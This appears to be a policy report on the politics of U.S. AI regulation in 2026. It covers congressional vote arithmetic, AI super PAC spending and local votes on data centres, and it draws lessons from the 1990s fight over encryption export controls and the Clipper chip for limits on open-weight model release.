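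On Tuesday, Johnson said that companies could slow down if they wanted to. But he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Several Republican senators said they didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would advance. Tillis rejected Trump's use of the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to make some of them law later. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

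The same day, Bannon and Sanders both appeared at an event in Washington called the Pro-Human AI Assembly. Trahan, who also attended, said her own bill should "just be the start". The joint appearance of a populist Republican and a democratic socialist suggests that fear of AI can bring together people who disagree on most other issues. But Bannon has no vote in Congress, so his presence is weak evidence that Republican members would support a pause.

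On September 29, two weeks after dismissing the whole issue, Trump hosted Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and other executives at the White House. Asked why the public should trust them to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The document also says that turning its steps into laws or regulations may make sense "over time".

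While the executives were in town, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating a federal AI safety board with binding standards. Any senator can block such a request, and Cruz did. He said the bill would give too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that a federal standard also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, argued against self-regulation, saying that some of the companies were about to sell shares to the public, which gave them a strong reason to put profit first.

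A single objection ended the attempt, so the attempt doesn't show how many Republicans would have voted for the bill. Hawley came closest to Warner's position. In a newspaper article that day, he called for mandatory testing of models before release, on national security grounds.

### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. They will hold 56 Senate seats, including two held by independents who caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). By November 24, Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans at least 173 (ABC News, 2026, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats*). Three seats were undecided, one in Minnesota and two in Louisiana, where runoffs will be held in December.

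The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote together.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A veto is harder to override in the Senate than in the House. An override would need the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans (11 of 44) but less than a fifth of House Republicans (31).

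Assuming that all Senate Democrats would support a moratorium is optimistic. The new majority includes moderates from Republican-leaning states, such as Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas, who may be more cautious than Sanders about shutting down part of an industry. Each Democrat who votes no or stays away has to be replaced by another Republican. If ten Democratic senators refused to support a moratorium, the bill would need 14 Republicans to end a filibuster and 21 to override a veto. In the House, by contrast, Democrats could lose the votes of at least 41 of their own members and still pass a bill.

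If Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz agree on a mild bill, it could attract far more than four Republicans and might get Trump's signature. But Cruz wants it to deal with state laws, and the more of them it displaces, the more Democrats it will lose. A bill based on Hawley's idea of mandatory testing falls in between. One Republican has publicly supported the principle, and the bill would need at least three more to reach a final vote. Tillis can't be one of them, because he retires in January.

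### The dispute over a select committee

Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should write AI laws. Several Senate committees, including Commerce, Judiciary and Intelligence, have a claim to jurisdiction over AI, and a bill can stall while they argue over who should handle it. On September 29, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The Senate creates select committees for particular subjects. They can hold hearings and hire experts, but they can send bills to the full Senate only if the resolutions that create them grant that power.

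The proposal became part of the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. In a letter on November 19, Hickenlooper asked both candidates, Van Hollen and the incumbent, Chuck Schumer of New York, to have a plan ready on the first day, and suggested a select committee to work alongside the existing ones. By the next day, Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

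Van Hollen preferred a bipartisan joint committee and wanted existing committees to do more to oversee the industry. He also promised to bring bipartisan bills to the floor, including ones that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and establish liability for developers. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that he wanted to change congressional procedures so that powerful companies could no longer stall bills indefinitely.

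Congress can create either kind of committee by resolution, without the president's signature. But senators can filibuster such a resolution, so Democrats would probably need some Republican cooperation even for this. A new committee would also take time to hire staff and could become a substitute for legislation. Schumer's private forums on AI for senators in 2023 led to a policy roadmap in 2024 but no binding federal safety law.

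Schumer beat Van Hollen in the secret ballot for Senate Democratic leader on December 1. The result is weak evidence of how Senate Democrats view AI regulation. *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (MPR News, 2026) reports that the two men agreed on most issues and that Van Hollen based his case on the need for a new face. AI will also have to compete for Senate floor time, because Democrats plan to use their first 100 days for quick votes on reversing cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and on restoring health insurance tax credits.

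## What did voters and campaign money do in the 2026 elections?

In 2026, groups funded by the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races, and voters in dozens of towns decided whether to restrict the data centres that AI runs on. The congressional results are weak evidence of opinion on AI, because most voters chose candidates for other reasons. Voters in the towns faced a more direct question, but it was about data centres rather than AI models.

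### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. According to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, the network's main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through a group called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

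Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. It too has money from an AI company's leaders. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money went to elections. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies that disagree about regulation.

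AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million, but that figure counts donations instead of spending and includes groups that don't disclose their donors.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then became much more cautious. Sledge's analysis of federal filings found that, by late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started with about $100 million and still had just over $20 million after the election. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money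 in politics was clearly not working.

### Alex Bores and "Data Center Darline"

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for a safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside groups spent over $40 million in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the year.

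Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future thus helped defeat a prominent opponent without replacing him with an ally. Its money can't fully explain the result, because Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. A member of Congress considering sponsoring a safety bill could still take the race as a warning, since few members can expect $15 million from a friendly network.

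Leading the Future's largest spending on a close general election was in South Carolina's Senate race. American Mission and another super PAC, which supports data centres, spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won by 51.1 percent to 46.7. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a lower figure for AI spending on Graham, nearly $4.1 million.

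The table combines Sataua's and White's figures for seven competitive races.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R), with an allied group | None listed | Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | None listed | Don Davis (D) |
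| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

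Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of its four. Safety groups' record in these races was mixed, though Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they "won big". Party explains the results much better than AI policy does. Democrats won all six of the races in which they had a candidate, whichever network was involved.

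### Why a win rate proves little

A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political spending network, was the model for the AI groups, and its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side.

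The win rate in close races doesn't show whether the money mattered. Donors look for candidates with good prospects, so the winners might have won without it. The losers might have lost by more without it. Researchers would need to compare similar races with and without the spending, which is difficult in a year when the whole country moved towards one party.

It is just as hard to tell whether AI as an issue decided any of these races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI didn't decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. That view fits better with the low priority voters gave AI in the polls. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) also reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on many of the same worries,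 including job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. If both candidates promise to protect children from chatbots, a voter can't choose between them on that issue.

Ohio's Senate race shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a win. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centres a central theme of his campaign and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won, but he had represented Ohio in the Senate for 18 years and was running in a very good year for Democrats, so his victory doesn't show that Ohioans want to license AI models.

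### Forty-one votes on data centres

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres, according to CNBC's count, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. By mid-November, it had lost 46 of the 47 measures held so far in 2026, according to McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026).

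This near-perfect record probably overstates national opposition to data centres. Residents usually organise a ballot measure where a project has already angered people, so towns that welcome data centres are less likely to hold a vote.

The measures also varied a lot in strictness. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports five full bans and twelve partial ones among the 27 restrictions or statements of opposition that voters approved on November 3. In the other 13 contests the industry lost, voters opposed data centres by rejecting a measure. Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory.

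Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Defiance and three other towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 homes. That limit allows small data centres but excludes the largest AI sites, some of which are designed for 1,000 megawatts or more. Defiance is in a county where Trump won about two thirds of the vote in 2024. Trapnell also lists outright bans in Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, all in counties where Trump did even better.

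Strongly Republican areas therefore voted against an industry that Republicans in Congress tend to support. On data centres, congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a Newsweek scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). A Republican member who supports the industry in Washington may face more opposition at home than national polls of Republicans suggest.

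The industry's only win was in Harwood, a small town near Fargo, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure on large projects by 325 to 105, or about 76 percent to 24. According to Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, the measure would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve such projects, but it would not have banned them. North Dakota gave Trump about two thirds of its vote in 2024, though a state's lean is only a rough guide to that of one town.

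Harwood's vote is weak evidence of support for AI. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that Applied Digital was already developing there. The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to calling the result a simple referendum on data centres. Residents who proposed the measure blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

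### Electricity bills or fear of AI?

People can oppose a data centre without wanting any limit on AI models. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Trapnell adds water use, noise and land use. Residents with these complaints might also have voted against a steelworks.

The available polls cover states or the whole country, not the voters in these towns. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February and March 2026, in which 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. In the same survey, 65 percent said the government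 had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 percent of Republicans. That both views are common doesn't show that one causes the other.

Navigator Research's message test is the best evidence that costs matter more. A call to protect consumers did far better in it than a call to slow or stop construction. Many opponents might change their minds if companies covered the full cost of their electricity, even though the models would be no safer.

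Some evidence points the other way. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports that research by Blue Rose, a Democratic polling firm, found that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat". *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns. For some people, a data centre may be the only part of the AI industry they can vote on. Supporters of AI controls could win these voters over, but a vote against a data centre doesn't show which rules for models they would accept.

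### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment and to guard against dangerous AI. More than 230 environmental and other advocacy groups had already asked Congress for a halt. The proposal unites people who fear AI itself with people who mainly object to its economic and environmental effects.

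That alliance could break up once Congress dealt with electricity prices, since people who care only about their bills would have less reason to keep the halt. Democrats would also have to resist pressure from unions, which have defended data centres, according to Transformer. Construction workers have a direct interest in building them.

Hashim thinks the new Congress might consider data centre moratoriums, but Trump is unlikely to sign one, because his administration has made the AI industry central to its economic programme.

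### Limiting compute through planning rules

Local rules could slow frontier AI without a federal law, so they don't need 60 votes in the Senate or the president's approval. Training a large model requires a data centre, which needs land and usually some form of local approval. Towns can refuse that approval under ordinary planning powers, without having to prove that AI is dangerous or define a dangerous model.

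After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data centre capacity, according to Hashim. But an affected project may still go ahead later or elsewhere. For example, moratoriums might affect 45 of 100 planned units of capacity. If 30 of those units moved to other towns, 10 opened a year late and companies cancelled 5, the country would eventually lose only 5 percent of the planned capacity.

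Companies can often move, because the United States has more than 35,000 municipalities and townships, and many rural areas have few planning rules. Their choice is narrower because they need power and fibre connections, but they can also build on federal land. The Trump administration has offered federal land for data centres, and local planning rules often don't apply there. Some companies might build abroad, where American officials would find it harder to monitor training.

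Planning rules are also a poor way to target frontier AI. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a site that stores hospital records and one that trains a frontier model. Data centres already running can continue to operate, and a company short of capacity could keep its chips for training and raise prices for customers. Local bans would then make AI more expensive to use before they slowed the development of more capable models.

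State legislatures can override local bans too. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing, a method of drilling for oil and gas, with about 59 percent of the vote. Six months later, the state passed a law overriding local bans, and Denton repealed its ban the following month. A state that wants data centres could override local bans on them in the same way, and right-to-compute laws like Montana's already give developers a way to challenge some local restrictions.

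## What did the fight over encryption in the 1990s show about federal control of software?

Software has no building site, so a town can't block it by refusing permission to build, as it can with a data centre. The federal government largely abandoned its best-known attempt to control software. During the 1990s, officials tried to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption and to ensure that police could still wiretap American communications. Their plan for an encryption chip that the government could unlock failed within a few years, and by January 2000 they had dropped most of the export limits.

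People who expect strict limits on AI to fail often cite this dispute, known as the crypto wars. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, present it as a broad alliance's victory over a mistaken policy. They wrote for New America, a think tank, to discourage new limits on encryption, so it helps to check their account against documents from the time.

### Encryption as a munition

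Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Computers store a key as a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values. If the scrambling method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper must try keys until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try but adds almost no work for the user's computer.

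For most of the twentieth century, almost no one but soldiers, diplomats and spies had strong encryption. The State Department kept encryption products on the U.S. Munitions List, under the same laws as rocket launchers, as the computer scientist Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Americans could make, sell and use any encryption at home, but they needed a licence to export it, and offering a free program for download counted as exporting.

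The government generally let companies export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. It considered longer keys case by case and approved some for uses such as financial transactions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had an obvious interest in limiting exports to encryption its computers could break.

According to Kehl and colleagues, companies such as Microsoft and Lotus had to make versions of their products with weaker encryption for foreign customers. Many companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so they also sold the weak one at home. Export rules therefore left many Americans with poor security, although no law restricted what encryption they could use.

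### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

In January 1991, Senator Joe Biden added a clause to an anti-terrorism bill saying that communications systems should let the government obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed it. The clause was nonbinding, and it failed. But Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, later said it prompted him to release PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. He published it in June 1991, and The Independent reported that a friend copied it to the internet.

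PGP soon spread around the world, and the Customs Service began to investigate how it had left the country. In *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (1993), Zimmermann told a House subcommittee that he was a target of the investigation. He said he had written the program from published research and that somebody abroad could easily have done the same. Amnesty International was already using PGP to protect its people overseas.

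Prosecutors closed the Zimmermann case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that the prosecutor, William Keane, had consulted the Justice Department and other officials, so the decision was not purely local. Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois (1996), suggests two possible reasons in *News Release*: Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or the government might have feared that a court would strike the law down. Dubois's role gave him reason to favor these explanations, but he also warned readers that exporting encryption was still illegal. Keane gave a similar warning, which McCullagh (1996), in *Zimmermann case is dropped*, quotes from the Wall Street Journal: "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export."

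A conviction would have punished Zimmermann and might have frightened other programmers, but it could not have recalled the copies people abroad already had.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls from an ordinary telephone. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the chip on April 16, 1993. It offered strong encryption, but the government would hold a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow.

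A wiretap on a Clipper phone would have worked like this:

1. The chip encrypts the call with Skipjack, a secret NSA method, using an 80-bit key for that call.
2. The chip also sends a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field contains the chip's serial number (32 bits), the key for the call (80 bits), which the chip has encrypted with its own permanent key, and a checksum (16 bits), a short number for detecting errors or tampering.
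3. The police record both the call and the access field. They unlock the field with a key common to all Clipper chips, which reveals the serial number.
4. They show their legal authorisation to two escrow agents, one in the Treasury and the other in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each agent holds half of the information needed to reconstruct that chip's permanent key.
5. The police combine the halves, recover the key for the call and listen.

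Because the key was split, neither agent could unlock a call alone. The scheme was voluntary and gave the police no new legal power to wiretap. But the government planned to make Clipper the standard by buying several thousand of the devices. In February 1994, it also announced easier exports for products that contained the chip (White House, 1994). Elmer-DeWitt (1994) pointed out in Time magazine that if Clipper became standard, people who bought another system might have "an untappable phone but no one to call".

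Opponents also suspected that a ban on other encryption would come next. In 1993 the White House declined to rule one out, calling it a fundamental question for its policy review. By February 1994, officials had promised not to propose such a law.

### Public opposition and Blaze's flaw

NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports 298 public comments on Clipper from companies, trade groups and individuals, nearly all opposed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), then a young digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, and over 80 percent of the 298 repeated its arguments. The comments show how well the opponents had organised, but not what the public thought. NIST approved the standard anyway, expecting the escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to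 run.

Yankelovich Partners polled 1,000 Americans for Time and CNN around the start of March 1994. Two thirds said that protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps, and 80 percent opposed the Clipper chip after the pollsters told them about it. Many had probably never heard of the chip before, so their answers may have depended heavily on how the pollsters described it.

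Later that spring, Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratories, found a way to use Skipjack without giving the police access. A receiving chip wouldn't decrypt a call until it had received a valid access field. But it didn't know the other chip's permanent key, so it couldn't tell whether the key inside the field was genuine. All it could check was the 16-bit checksum, which has only

$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

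possible values. A user could therefore feed made-up fields to a chip until it accepted one, which would take about 65,000 tries. The other person's chip would accept the same field, but the police would recover only a useless key from it.

Someone leaked Blaze's paper to the New York Times, which put the story on its front page. NIST (1994) replied on June 2 that the government had still met its "basic design objective". Kehl and colleagues call the flaw Clipper's "final death blow". Blaze thinks the chip would have failed anyway. A growing database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves and spies, and Clipper required special hardware even though ordinary computers could encrypt messages almost for free. AT&T's Clipper phone attachment cost more than $1,000, and no other company made a full product with the chip.

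The standard remained in effect for more than twenty-one years, until NIST withdrew it on October 19, 2015, according to the official record for the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The government had managed to adopt the standard, but it never achieved its purpose because the government couldn't make people buy the chip.

Officials kept trying to save key escrow after Clipper failed. In later versions, private companies would hold the keys, and software makers that took part could export stronger products. Foreign governments didn't want the system either, and in 1997 the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it.

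### Why weak keys failed

The 40-bit export limit became harder to defend every year, because faster computers could try more keys. In 1995, two French graduate students used idle computers at their school to recover a 40-bit key from Netscape, an early web browser, in a few days and at no cost to them.

In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated that a more serious attacker could use a circuit board costing about $400 to find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at eight cents per key. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use, and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for twenty years. IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) notes that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had hired them. Their findings gave the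 alliance a useful argument against the export limit, but other experts could easily check the arithmetic.

The government's own encryption standard, DES, used 56-bit keys. In July 1998, EFF showed that these were too short as well. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try 92 billion keys per second, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. The times needed to try every possible key were

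$$\frac{2^{40}}{92 \times 10^9} \approx 12 \text{ seconds}, \qquad \frac{2^{56}}{92 \times 10^9} \approx 783{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

| Key length | Possible keys | Time for EFF's machine to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | About 10<sup>20</sup> years |

An attacker has to try half the possible keys on average. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a small nonprofit, broke 56-bit encryption in 56 hours after trying only about a quarter of them. Two months later, the Clinton administration let companies export products with 56-bit encryption without a licence.

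Officials could not solve this problem by changing the limit on key length, because any key short enough for the NSA to break would eventually be short enough for criminals and foreign spies to break too. None of them could break a 128-bit key.

### Who joined the coalition

Software and computer companies made most of the economic argument. In 1993, 26 large computer companies, including Apple and IBM, criticised the Clipper chip through their trade association. An Apple lobbyist exaggerated in telling Time that industry was "unanimous", since AT&T was building the Clipper phone while belonging to a group that had written to President Clinton with concerns about the chip. Companies were more united against the limits on encryption exports, which cost them foreign sales.

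Civil liberties groups filed lawsuits and built public pressure. EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified in Congress and helped defend Zimmermann. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility ran an internet petition against Clipper that had 45,000 signatures by March 1994, a large number when few people were online. These groups worked closely with leading cryptographers, including Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of the mathematics behind PGP, so officials could not easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology.

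Conservatives wary of government power became more important after Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995. Republican Senator Conrad Burns of Montana introduced a bill to prohibit mandatory key escrow, and EPIC's director testified in favour of it (Rotenberg 1996, *EPIC Testimony on Crypto Legislation*). Republican Senator John Ashcroft of Missouri compared key escrow to requiring telephone jacks outside every house for police use. Democrats such as Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Maria Cantwell had already opposed Clipper, even though it came from a Democratic president. Cantwell is now a senator and has her own frontier AI framework.

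The exporters wanted sales, the civil liberties groups wanted privacy and the conservatives wanted a weaker federal government. All of them could get what they wanted if the government simply stopped restricting encryption, so they never had to agree on a new system of rules.

### Source code in court

Under the export rules, a program's legality could depend on the form in which it was published. In 1994, the State Department told engineer Phil Karn that he could send a printed book on encryption abroad, but not a floppy disk containing the book's source code. Karn argued that this violated the First Amendment, but a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

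Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, was more successful. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and argued that requiring him to get a licence first was a prior restraint. In May 1999, a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that the export limits violated free speech, as The Independent's *Meet Big Brother's worst nightmare* reported. But the court withdrew the ruling a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein's victory never became a binding precedent.

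Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In April 2000, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that courts could consider what the code does when it runs, and they sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules Junger had challenged.

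The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The lawsuits mattered mainly because the government might lose, which gave officials another reason to retreat.

### How the export limits ended

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) advised the government to promote encryption. Thirteen of the study committee's 16 members had security clearances, and those 13 concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without the classified details. This weakened an argument officials often made, that they knew more than they could reveal.

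The committee opposed any law against making, selling or using encryption in the United States. It was more cautious about exports than many of the people who cited it. It wanted the government to relax export controls gradually without abolishing them, starting with products that used 56-bit DES. It thought that widespread encryption was inevitable, but that keeping some controls could "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust.

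Congress was moving faster than the administration to loosen controls on encryption. In March 1996, Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have blocked mandatory key escrow and lifted most export limits. The bill eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House but too few to override a veto. It was never enacted, though Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) describes the right to strong encryption as having "almost" become law.

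The administration made most of the changes itself:

- **November 1996:** President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Companies could export stronger products if they agreed to work towards key escrow.
- **September 1998:** Companies could export 56-bit products without a licence or a plan for key escrow.
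- **January 2000:** The Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most foreign customers, and freed the export of open source code. Limits remained for countries under sanctions and for some foreign government customers.

Vice President Al Gore, who had championed Clipper, announced the first two changes. He said in October 1996 that the new policy would meet many of the aims of the bills before Congress. The threat of the SAFE Act therefore seems to have pushed the administration to change its policy, even though the bill never passed.

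Foreign competition made export controls harder to justify. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, in nearly 70 countries, and judged those products to be about as good as American ones. A year earlier, the Economic Strategy Institute had projected that export controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. That projection was uncertain, as its wide range shows, but it was much easier to verify that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere.

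Public opinion later turned against encryption, but the limits did not return. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a Newsweek poll asked about reducing encryption to help the FBI and CIA monitor suspected terrorists, even if it infringed on privacy and affected business. *Clarification and exact wording of encryption poll question* (McCullagh, 2001) reports that 54 percent were in favour and 39 percent against. By then, banks and online shops relied on strong encryption every day, so a new limit would have taken away something millions of people used.

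The argument returned in 2014, when Apple and Google announced stronger encryption on their phones. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* explains that officials who wanted access to encrypted data emphasized terrorism more than they had in the Clipper debate. In June 2015, the House voted overwhelmingly against funding any attempt to require such access.

### The wiretap law that survived

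One control from the same years, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), is still in force. Congress passed it in October 1994, and it requires telephone companies to design their networks to allow lawful wiretaps. The FBI had worried that digital telephone equipment would make wiretaps impossible.

Time's article described critics attacking Clipper and the wiretap bill together, and two thirds of the people in its poll said private phone calls mattered more than police wiretaps. Congress still passed the wiretap bill about seven months later, so public opposition alone can't explain why Clipper failed.

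CALEA had several advantages over Clipper. The companies it covered had cables and switches in the United States, so they could not move abroad, and they already answered to a federal regulator. Customers didn't have to buy anything, and few would notice a difference. Congress authorised $500 million to help the companies pay for changes to existing equipment. Most people saw the law as preserving a power the police already had, whereas under Clipper the government would have held everybody's encryption keys.

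Under pressure from privacy groups, CALEA's supporters also gave up its most controversial part. They accepted that a phone company doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. This exemption separated CALEA from the fight over encryption, but it also left a large gap, because a person who encrypts a message before it reaches the network can still keep the police from reading it.

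In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband providers and many internet phone services. In 2024, the FBI confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The access that companies build for the police can evidently attract spies, as Clipper's critics had warned, but Congress left the law in place.

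### Where the comparison with open-weight models holds

The encryption dispute is a close match for limits on open-weight release because published weights are easy to copy. Suppose a model has 500 billion weights and each takes up two bytes. The whole file is about one terabyte, and over a one-gigabit internet connection it would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{10^9 \text{ bits per second}} = 8{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

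to download, or a little over two hours. After that, the government could no more recall the model than it could recall PGP. A ban would affect only later releases.

An export rule for model weights would probably also limit publication in the United States, as the encryption rule did, because anything on a public website is available abroad. Developers would then argue, as Bernstein did, that the rule was a prior restraint on speech, but their case would be weaker because people can't read weights as they read source code.

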